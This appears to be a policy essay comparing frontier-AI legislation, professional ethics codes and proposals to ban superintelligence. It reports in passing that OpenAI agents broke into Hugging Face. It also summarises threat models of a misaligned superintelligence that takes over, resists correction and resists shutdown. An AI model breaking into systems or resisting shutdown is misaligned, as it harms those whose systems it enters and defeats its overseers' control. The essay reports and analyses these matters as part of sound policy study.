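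Obernolte and Trahan published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. It combined safety rules with an override (pre-emption) of state laws on developing AI models. According to the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the override would have ended after three years and left alone state laws on how people use AI. The draft would still have displaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In the same article, Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs an AI advocacy group, objected that the draft turned a minimum standard for state laws into a maximum. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also opposed the override.

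In July, the FRONTIER Act took up the draft's safety rules but changed its override of state law. The bill would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. States could still protect children, regulate companies that use AI and enforce general laws. Some critics still attack the draft's override, which would last three years. The bill's override is narrower but would last until Congress repealed it.

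Roman Yampolskiy, co-author of the 2015 survey of responses to AGI risk, called the bill a "positive step" in the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026). But the White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Trahan is now rewriting the bill so that it overrides only weaker state laws, and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. She has published a summary but not the full text. The original bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January, so somebody must introduce a new one.

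Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists several competing proposals. Representative Ted Lieu wants developers to keep the technical means to shut down their systems, and Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to let people sue over hacking by AI agents. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would require prompt reports of safety incidents, including loss of control over autonomous agents. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further and ban superintelligence.

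In early December, AP found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law, or on whether federal rules should override state ones. Trump, who signed a voluntary accord with AI companies in September, can also veto whatever Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators. The Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

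### State or federal rules

The case for a single federal rule is simplest where risks cross state lines. A cyberattack by a model trained in California can hit a hospital in Ohio. Even Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who opposes broad pre-emption, would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act also want to spare companies a "fifty-state patchwork," as Representative Scott Peters called it in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

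The argument about cost is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general. CCIA's chief economist estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. Schruers also fears for small businesses, but California and New York aim their main safety duties at developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The two laws are also very similar. A company that already reports incidents to New York within 72 hours can easily meet California's 15-day limit.

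Defenders of state laws answer that states act while Congress does not, and that Congress can copy their experiments. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. But states already face federal pressure. Fiefia's own bill, which would have required safety plans and incident reports, died in the Utah Senate after a White House office called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

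Trahan's revision is a compromise in which federal law sets a minimum and states may exceed it. That would preserve stronger state laws but leave companies with some of the variation they object to. Courts would also have to decide which law is stronger. For example, a state might require reports within a day but only about deaths, while federal law allows three days but covers every loss of control.

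Rules on development can also be hard to distinguish from rules on use, a problem that the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* raises about the June draft. For example, a state might forbid hospitals to use any model whose developer has not published its test results. The rule would formally bind hospitals, but it would also put pressure on developers to publish.

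### Thresholds that age

Compute thresholds are convenient because a company knows how much computation it plans to use before training starts. The trouble is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that pace continued, the amount needed after t months would be

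C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/8),

where C₀ is the amount needed today. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ two years later, one-eighth as much. It would be just as capable and would fall well below the federal bill's threshold.

The largest developers would probably stay above the computation threshold, because they also use more computation each year. Companies that reproduce last year's abilities with less computation would fall below it. Whether that matters depends on the danger, since a model two years behind the frontier may pose little competitive threat to the leaders but still be able to help someone make a weapon.

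Lawmakers can let officials adjust the threshold for regulating AI models, which is much quicker than passing a new law. The EU AI Act does this fairly well. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but the European Commission can raise or lower that number. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or reach.

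The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to review the thresholds at least every two years but allows only increases. Raising them would exempt developers of models that had become ordinary, but officials could not lower them to cover a dangerous model that had become cheap to train.

A second reply is to tie duties to capability or spending. Capability is closer to what legislators care about, but someone has to test a model to find out whether the duties apply, and a developer the law doesn't yet cover has no obligation to run the test. Spending is easier to check in a company's accounts. But the federal bill applies its spending tests only to developers that have already crossed the compute threshold, so they miss efficient newcomers. A law could avoid this by covering any developer that crossed either the compute or the spending threshold.

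### Slow legislatures

The EU's AI Act shows how slowly law can respond to advances in AI. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the draft had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during negotiations, but the Commission could not fine developers of such models until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

In Congress, the June draft covered so many subjects that as many as eight House committees could have claimed jurisdiction over part of it, so it was split into 11 bills. None had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). At the December panel, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive law within a year, and Schruers expected only some movement.

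Even after a law is signed, it takes time to work. The FRONTIER Act allows 180 days for writing the main regulations. It also gives the largest developers a year to hire a verifier, starting when the first verifier able to take on work gets its licence. If the president signed the bill in July 2027 and that verifier got its licence in April 2028, the largest developers could wait until April 2029 to hire one.

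Supporters answer that legislators need to act only once if they give an agency power to update the details. Under the bill, the Under Secretary would review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year, and the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order without waiting for Congress. These powers would help the law keep up with change after it is enacted, but they wouldn't make Congress enact it any sooner. States have moved faster. California enacted SB 53 about nine months after its introduction, which is a practical argument against a federal override of state laws that takes effect before federal duties do. The bill as introduced sets no delay for its override, while its main duties on large developers begin a year after enactment.

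### Developers abroad

A national law cannot require a foreign government to restrain its developers. If American rules slowed only American companies, foreign rivals might catch up.

Advocates usually argue that laws can influence foreign companies because those companies want customers. The EU AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and requires most foreign providers to appoint a representative there. The FRONTIER Act covers developers operating in American interstate or foreign commerce. A company that depends on American or European sales therefore has good reason to comply. It may also find it cheaper to follow one set of safety procedures everywhere than to build a separate model for each market.

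Regulators who control access to a market have much less leverage over a company that can earn enough at home, and none over a government that trains a model for its own use. Both texts also do little to restrain their own governments. The EU law exempts AI used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, and the American bill excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

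## The case for professional ethics, and whether codes change conduct

Legislatures take time to pass AI laws, and a national law has little force abroad. Supporters of professional ethics think the people who develop AI can fill part of the gap. An engineer usually learns of a dangerous test result before any official does and can object the same day. A professional society can publish advice without waiting for a legislature to vote, and its members work in many countries. If enough skilled people refuse to work on a legal but dangerous project, their employer may have to drop it.

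Volkswagen's diesel scandal shows that practitioners can spot a problem early and still fail to stop it. The company sold cars with software that cut pollution only when it detected an official test. According to *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018), software engineers objected to management but did not go to the authorities. The paper cites an estimate that the extra pollution caused 59 early deaths in the United States.

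### What medical bodies tell doctors

The British Medical Association published a discussion paper on cognitive enhancement in 2007. It was meant to start a public debate and gave doctors no rule to follow.

The American Academy of Neurology issued practical guidance two years later, because healthy patients were already asking neurologists for drugs to improve memory and attention. The academy's ethics committee recognised that such prescribing falls outside the traditional goals of medicine but found it generally acceptable, according to HCPLive's *One pill makes you smarter*. A neurologist may therefore grant or refuse a healthy adult's request.

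A doctor under investigation could cite this advice in court as evidence that prescribing Ritalin to a healthy adult served the "legitimate medical purpose" that federal rules require.

However, guidance that leaves the choice to each doctor does little to limit supply. If one neurologist in five would write the prescription, a patient who asked ten at random would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of finding a willing one.

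The academy is stricter about children. It and two other neurological societies advise doctors to refuse when parents ask for stimulants for a healthy child, NEJM Journal Watch reported.

Doctors may be more cautious than their guidance requires. Banjo, Nadler and Reiner (2010) surveyed physicians in Canada and the United States about hypothetical enhancers that regulators had approved for healthy adults. Safety was the physicians' main concern, and they were more willing to prescribe for older patients than for younger ones. But physicians may prescribe differently for real patients than they say they would in a survey.

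The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) has taken a firmer position on embryo selection. In *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (December 2025), its ethics and practice committees advised clinics not to offer polygenic screening to patients, even for disease, but said researchers could continue to study it under an institutional review board. The committees called selection for intelligence outside the scope of reproductive medicine and declined to discuss it further.

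The committees objected to disease screening mainly because polygenic scores predict too little. The scores account for only 5–10% of the clinical variation in the conditions tested, and most of the underlying data come from adults of Western European descent. The committees also warned that a company can make a small benefit sound large. Screening might reduce the risk of type 1 diabetes by 35%, but only about 0.34% of Americans have the disease, so the absolute reduction is about 0.12 percentage points (0.35 × 0.34). On those figures, parents would have to select about 830 children to prevent one case.

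ASRM has little power to enforce this advice, and the committees said they did not mean to dictate an exclusive course of treatment. That disclaimer would make it harder for a state medical board to discipline a doctor who ignored the advice. About a year later, Nucleus Genomics was still offering predictions of an embryo's intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*. The company could not sell such a test if every IVF clinic refused to take cells from embryos for it.

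A law could give such advice more force. Tennessee now requires IVF clinics to belong to the Society for Assisted Reproductive Technology, an ASRM affiliate, to be certified. If that society expelled clinics for offering intelligence scores, a Tennessee clinic would have to stop offering them or risk its certification, while a clinic in a state without such a rule would lose only its membership.

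### Codes, licences and oaths for AI engineers

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) adopted its first code of ethics in 1972 and last revised it in 2018. Under the current version, members should avoid harm, report risks they notice and take extraordinary care with machine-learning systems. Members of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) promise to put public safety first and to disclose dangers promptly.

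Professional associations once hoped that codes would let them regulate themselves. Kremer explains in *Social, Ethical and Professional Issues* that associations usually had a list of violations and an ethics board that could punish them. ACM now puts more emphasis on education, and its code booklet refers readers to case studies and the "Ask an Ethicist" blog.

AI researchers have also written principles outside the professional societies. In January 2017 a group met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975, and agreed on 23 principles. Among these are that development teams should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety, and that AI systems that improve themselves should be strictly controlled. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed the principles, but signatories faced no penalty for breaking them.

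Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, finds it odd that governments license professionals but not the people who build systems to replace their judgment. He suggests that licensing start with developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police.

American experience with voluntary licences is discouraging. The national council that sets engineering exams dropped its software exam in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it in six years. Most software engineers had no reason to take it, because they could work without a licence. A compulsory licence would avoid that problem, but lawmakers would have to decide which of the programmers, mathematicians, chip specialists and many others who build a frontier model needed one.

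An oath is simpler to introduce. In 2018 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni drafted a version of the Hippocratic oath for AI practitioners. It would rely on conscience and the opinion of colleagues.

Whistleblower laws make it safer for employees to speak up. California's SB 53 forbids large AI developers to punish employees whose job is to assess or manage safety risks for reporting catastrophic risks, and requires those developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer in another department who found a danger might have to rely on general employment law. Even so, such protection could help someone in the Volkswagen engineers' position more than a code that only adds a duty to report.

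### Testing the ACM code

McNamara and colleagues tested whether the ACM code changes what developers decide. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professionals, and asked each to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half were told that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The rest were told that it was based on the ACM code, and they saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. Everyone then read 11 short dilemmas, most based on real cases, and for each one chose between two actions or answered "unsure".

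The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. In a dilemma resembling the Volkswagen case, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code (43%) were willing to write software that would evade a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not (38%).

The result is weaker than it looks, because the groups were small. For the Volkswagen dilemma, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two groups of professionals is

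1.96 × √(0.43 × 0.57 / 49 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 56) ≈ 0.19,

or 19 percentage points. The code might have made professionals 13 points less willing to write the software, or 24 points more willing. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample might have revealed an effect. They also measured what people said they would do, with no boss or deadline to worry about.

Members of the comparison group had just read that their new employer had strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general reminder to behave well, not with the absence of any message about ethics.

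News of the Volkswagen scandal may have had more effect than the code. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal in their answers, and none of them would write the test-evading software. The other students were significantly more willing to. However, students who follow the news may be more careful anyway, and only one professional mentioned the scandal.

Research in other fields is divided on whether codes change conduct. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical choices when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect. Mittelstadt is more pessimistic, but he lists a 1996 study by McCabe and colleagues among those that found little effect, while McNamara and colleagues count it among the six that found fewer unethical choices.

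Mittelstadt also cites a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, that helps to explain the disagreement. Simply having a code had no detectable effect. Codes reduced unethical behaviour only when an organisation made them part of its culture and actively enforced them. If that is right, the ACM experiment tested a code under conditions where it was least likely to work, because participants faced no consequences for ignoring it.

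Enforcement is hard to find in AI companies. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali and colleagues interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. They struggled to get attention for ethics when their companies prioritised product launches, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they depended on. Those who raised problems took considerable personal risks. Interviews cannot show how common these difficulties are, but engineers without an ethics role would probably struggle more.

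### Why medicine may be a poor model

By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published principles for ethical AI, and many of these principles resembled those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argues that they are unlikely to work as well in AI as in medicine, for four reasons.

The first difference between medicine and AI development is in their aims. A doctor and a patient both want the patient to get better, and the doctor has a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and their companies' managers answer to shareholders. The people a model harms may be neither customers nor users.

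Medicine also has a longer history of learning from its failures. The American Medical Association wrote its first code in 1847 and has since expanded it into detailed guidance on many kinds of practice. AI developers come from many disciplines and share no comparable tradition. The ACM and IEEE codes are short and general.

The third difference is that AI developers have few tested ways to put principles into practice. Hospitals have ethics committees and past cases that help staff apply a principle such as "do no harm" to a particular patient. Two AI teams can both promise a "fair" system and build quite different ones, because they disagree about what fairness requires.

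Finally, medicine has accountability, since courts and licensing boards can punish a negligent doctor, whereas an AI engineer has no licence to lose.

Some of this is out of date, because the EU, California and New York have since passed laws under which companies developing frontier AI face penalties. But these laws don't affect an individual engineer's right to work. Mittelstadt would accept part of that approach, since he wanted AI ethics to focus more on companies and less on the failings of individual developers.

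The argument about vague principles is also weaker for catastrophic risks than for fairness. Hardly anyone thinks a model should help a stranger make a biological weapon. Developers disagree about how likely a model is to do so and how much testing is enough, and evidence can help answer those difficult questions.

Medicine's record is a bigger problem for the comparison. From 1932 to 1972, doctors at the US Public Health Service studied about 400 Black men in Alabama who had syphilis, and withheld penicillin even after it became the standard treatment. These doctors belonged to a profession with shared aims, a long ethical tradition and licences they could lose. They reported results in medical journals, but their colleagues did not stop the study. Peter Buxtun, a Public Health Service employee, complained internally for years, and the study ended only after he went to the press. Congress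 then passed the National Research Act of 1974, which led to federal rules on research with human subjects.

The syphilis study suggests that accountability is the most important of Mittelstadt's four conditions. The doctors' shared aims and professional traditions did not protect the patients, and reform came through publicity and law. By the same reasoning, a licence for AI engineers would achieve little if the licensing board never enforced it.

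### Can researchers bargain collectively?

One reply to Mittelstadt is that leading AI researchers have bargaining power that most doctors lack. They are scarce and expensive, and rival companies want to hire them, so a company that ignores an ethics code may still listen to them.

In a simple model, a company gives up a project when

kL > V,

where k is the number of researchers who would leave over it, L is the cost to the company of losing each one and V is the project's value. If losing a researcher costs $20 million and the project is worth $10 billion, more than 500 people would have to leave. One researcher who leaves alone gives up a job and changes almost nothing, so researchers have a collective action problem of their own.

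In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew it. This is good evidence that employees can stop their own company from doing something, but the Pentagon had other companies continue the work. Employees can also face serious consequences for protesting. Mittelstadt cites a report that organisers of a later Google walkout accused the company of retaliating against them.

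Employees may also use their power for other ends. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The staff showed that they could overrule a board, but they did so to keep their chief executive, and many owned company shares that could have lost value.

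This bargaining power may not last. If AI systems take over more of the research, losing a researcher will harm a company less, and it will take more people to stop a project.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter on the automation of AI research. It had 1,134 signatories on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and the total soon passed 1,200.

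The signatories warned that AI capabilities could start to advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter did not specify any tools, but they might include ways to check that every company had slowed down.

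The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter's signatories wanted the ability to slow down if necessary and did not ask anyone to do so yet. Some headlines nevertheless described the letter as a call for a slowdown. The limited request helped people with different views to sign. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the tools themselves before the government stepped in.

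The letter supports the claim that practitioners see dangers early, since many signatories work on the systems they are worried about. It is weaker evidence that practitioners can act on their own. The signatories wrote that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked a government for help rather than threatening to stop work.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, along with several of the company's other founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, so this was not simply workers confronting their employers. An employee who signs a letter alongside the boss takes less risk than one who reports the boss to a regulator.

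OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, and Altman said that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Meta declined to comment. In September Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow the release of more powerful systems, and other industry leaders backed him (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*).

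It is hard to know how much of this the letter caused. Only a week before it appeared, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Altman referred to that incident when he talked about slowing down. A company also gives up little by stating its support while its rivals remain free to continue.

### Sanctions and dropped projects

The sanctions that professional bodies impose and the projects that companies drop would be better evidence of whether codes work than statements of principle and surveys of good intentions, which cannot settle the question.

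Researchers could count how many of the clinics that offered polygenic scores for embryo selection before ASRM's opinion stopped afterwards. They could also compare Tennessee with states where clinics need not belong to a professional society. If the number of clinics offering scores fell only in Tennessee, that would suggest that the threat to certification mattered more than the advice. Medical boards' records would show whether doctors who supply enhancement drugs to healthy students ever lose their licences.

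In AI, the evidence would be a project that a company cancelled after its engineers objected on ethical grounds. Researchers would need to rule out ordinary commercial reasons and check whether a competitor took over the work. Commercial reasons don't explain why Google gave up its Pentagon contract, but a competitor did take over the work. A professional society could also publish how many complaints it receives and what it does about them. At Volkswagen, the punishment came from the courts. In 2017 a federal judge in Detroit sentenced James Liang, an engineer who had helped develop the software, to 40 months in prison.

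## The case for outright bans

Advocates of outright bans think some technologies could do harm so large and permanent that no later penalty would matter, so nobody should build them. Volkswagen engineer James Liang went to prison only after the company's cars had been polluting for years. His sentence may deter other engineers, but it came too late for anyone the pollution had killed. Advocates of bans also doubt that limited use, once allowed, would stay limited.

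### Giving up research

Joy made the best-known case of this kind in his 2000 essay. He argued for what he called relinquishment, which means limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He rejected two alternatives. People could settle in space, but they might take their problems with them. They could also build defences, such as the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal for a kind of immune system for the planet that would destroy dangerous self-replicating machines. Joy replied that this system might attack the living world instead, and that defences against the new technologies would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves.

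Joy wanted to restrict research as well as products because he expected that knowledge alone would enable misuse. He also thought research was hard to stop once it had momentum. The physicists who built the atomic bomb began out of fear that Hitler would get one, yet they carried on after Germany surrendered.

His main precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The United States reasoned that such weapons were hard to create but, once they existed, would be easy for hostile states and terrorists to copy. A treaty banning them followed in 1972, although the Soviet Union violated it.

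The US decision to abandon biological weapons is a weaker precedent than it looks, because the country gave up little. It had nuclear weapons and could continue with vaccines and other peaceful biology. Joy admitted that military and civilian work are harder to separate in genetics and robotics. In *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, the transhumanist Max More wrote that Joy belonged to a centuries-old tradition of rulers and clerics who attacked the pursuit of knowledge.

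### Safety, equality and human nature

Opponents of enhancement object to it on grounds of safety, equality or human nature. Safety concerns support a ban only until there is better evidence that enhancement is safe. Concerns about equality might justify a longer ban, though free access for everyone would address some of them. Objections based on human nature would still apply even if enhancement were safe and free.

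Recent calls for restraint on heritable genome editing are mostly based on safety concerns. In May 2025, three bodies that represent cell and gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium. Their members develop treatments that change patients' own cells in ways their children do not inherit, so they have a professional interest in the public distinguishing the two kinds of editing.

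*Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports that the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson argued in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2026 for enforceable international standards on heritable gene editing. An edit can hit the wrong part of the genome, and a gene that affects one trait may affect others. For example, a gene associated with intelligence may also be linked to anorexia nervosa. Ross and Dawson did not ask for a ban on embryo research, and Ross thinks American limits on federal funding have left too much of it to private interests.

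Ross and Dawson also object that future generations cannot consent to an inherited change. But no child consents to their genes, edited or not. The lack of consent is a good reason to demand stronger evidence of safety, though it is hard to see how it could rule out an edit that plainly benefited the child.

A moratorium based on safety could become permanent by default. Researchers can study edited embryos and animals, but they can't learn how an edit affects a person over a lifetime until someone has been born with it.

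In *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002), the lawyers George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi proposed a permanent treaty under which member countries would make it a crime to start a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or one carrying a deliberate heritable change. They feared that altered people might regard ordinary people as inferior and enslave or kill them, or that ordinary people might attack first. They therefore compared experiments that could alter the species to weapons of mass destruction.

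Genocide is a remote danger when editing can so far change only a few of the many variants that affect intelligence. But the treaty's rule is unusually clear, because it covers every heritable edit and nobody has to separate therapy from enhancement. It also forbids an edit to prevent Tay-Sachs disease, though only the rare couples who can produce no healthy embryo would need one. When both parents carry the Tay-Sachs gene, about three in four of their embryos will be free of the disease, and a clinic can find one by testing.

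The political scientist Francis Fukuyama made the best-known argument from human nature in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002). He held that people have equal rights because they share something apart from race, wealth, talent and other accidental traits. He called it "Factor X" and identified it with the whole combination of human reason, moral choice and emotion. If these depend on one another, improving one could damage the others. Even so, Fukuyama favoured regulating most techniques, though he wanted to ban reproductive cloning outright.

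Fukuyama also sat on the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush. In *Beyond Therapy* (2003) the council asked what people might lose even if enhancement were safe and fair. It worried that an achievement owed to a drug would be less the person's own, and that parents who chose their children's traits would find it harder to accept the children they got. The council proposed no legislation. Its worry about achievement seems overstated for stimulants, since a student who takes one still has to study.

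In *Humanity's End* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar objected only to radical enhancement, which raises abilities far beyond what is now possible for humans. A pill that improves concentration is acceptable on this view. Agar argued that some experiences are valuable to us because we are human. A radically enhanced person might lose interest in the friendships and projects that had made life worthwhile, and gain pleasures that no human has reason to want.

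Agar's argument is about what people have reason to want, and it does not settle what the law should forbid. A legal limit would also have to deal with gradual change. If each generation raised its children's intelligence by the equivalent of 5 IQ points, no parents would make a radical choice, but the tenth generation would be 45 points above the first.

The history of embryo testing gives some support to the fear that allowing limited uses leads to broader ones. Clinics first offered it for severe inherited diseases, and American companies now sell intelligence scores for embryos. Ross and Dawson fear that commercial interest will push the industry into editing embryos. Money from AI is already involved, since Sam Altman has helped finance Preventive, an embryo-editing company, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Is AI the End of the World as We Know It?* (2026).

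Britain has been better at keeping its limits in place. In 2015, Parliament voted to let clinics replace faulty mitochondria, which carry a little inherited DNA of their own, to prevent disease. Legislators openly made this exception to a ban on heritable changes, and clinics still may not select embryos for intelligence. So a limited permission need not expand when a regulator controls each extension.

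### Why some people want to ban superintelligence

Arguments for banning superintelligence are mostly about a kind of safety that trials cannot establish. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley non-profit, make the starkest case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

Yudkowsky and Soares start from how developers make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model's outputs score well, rather than writing its goals into it, and the resulting goals may differ from the intended ones in ways that appear only when the system has new options. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who sought energy-rich food and so left people with a taste for sweetness that they now satisfy with calorie-free sweeteners. They argue that a superintelligence with unintended goals would have uses for the resources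 people need to live, and that people could not stop it. Developers would have to succeed at the first attempt, since nobody would survive to correct a mistake.

Critics reply that AI abilities grow step by step, so developers can find and correct faults in weaker systems before building stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a correction tested on a system too weak to resist it may fail on one strong enough to resist. The dispute is largely about whether lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones.

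Under their proposed ban, an international authority would monitor anyone who owned more computing power than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024. Publishing research that made AI more efficient would be illegal, because each advance shrinks the data centre a violator has to hide. This restriction on publishing comes close to Joy's demand for limits on knowledge.

The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, published a milder demand in October 2025. The signatories of its superintelligence statement, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could do so safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of an earlier bill from Senator Sanders, quotes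 this demand alongside a 2023 open letter that asked for a pause of at least six months on models more powerful than GPT-4. Setting conditions, as the 2025 statement did, makes more sense than setting a minimum period if nobody knows how long the safety research will take. But the statement's signatories left open who would decide whether scientists agreed.

Some critics of the industry distrust the idea. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, they argue that companies talk about uncontrollable superintelligence to escape responsibility for what their products do now. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru would rather focus on present harms such as autonomous weapons. The critics' warning about the companies' motives is fair, but it does not show that the danger is unreal, and a law that could send executives to prison would make it harder for them to escape responsibility.

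### The Sanders and Casar bill

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate, H.R. 10538 in the House) on 23 September 2026. After the November elections, Landes reported in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that both versions were in committee. They will lapse in January unless Congress enacts them first.

Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence before they introduced the bill. Their earlier one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill as introduced covers systems that exceed human performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. It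 also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The law firm Crowell & Moring describes the definition of superintelligence differently, with criteria that include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission and to keep running despite attempts to shut the system down. The sponsors' summary instead treats unauthorised cyberattacks and resistance to shutdown as dangerous capabilities that companies would have to remove under federal supervision. If the firm's description is right, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face might already count as superintelligence, and the government would have to supervise their destruction.

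Stan reports that the bill would also pause work on advanced AI systems, which its section-by-section summary defines as those trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a developer could go ahead unless officials stopped it.

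Opponents of AI could use the staffing condition to prolong the pause. Congress could refuse to fund the department's posts, or the Senate could decline to confirm its head.

A person who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company would face the sponsors' "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution and a permanent end to its business. No company could treat dissolution as a cost of doing business, as it could a $1 million fine. But a government might hesitate to dissolve a company whose models hospitals and banks relied on.

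The sponsors argue that they are holding companies to their own commitments. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would stop or pause development if their models advanced faster than their safeguards, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Several AI company employees endorsed the bill. One, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

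### What the 10²⁵ line would cover

A ban has to cover dangerous systems without covering useful ones, and neither half of the superintelligence definition makes that easy. A system could beat people at most mental tasks without having harmful goals. Testing whether a system can disempower humanity is hard to do safely, and officials could run the test only after somebody had built the system. A criminal law also has to define in advance what it forbids, or a court may strike it down as too vague, and an amount of computation is a much clearer standard than either half of the definition.

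For a language model, engineers estimate training computation as

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) the model uses for each token, or piece of text, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, with 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the bill's threshold.

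The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model five months later. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek reported that V3 beat the large Llama model on most tests. The 10²⁵ threshold would therefore have paused work on the Llama model but not on V3, the stronger model.

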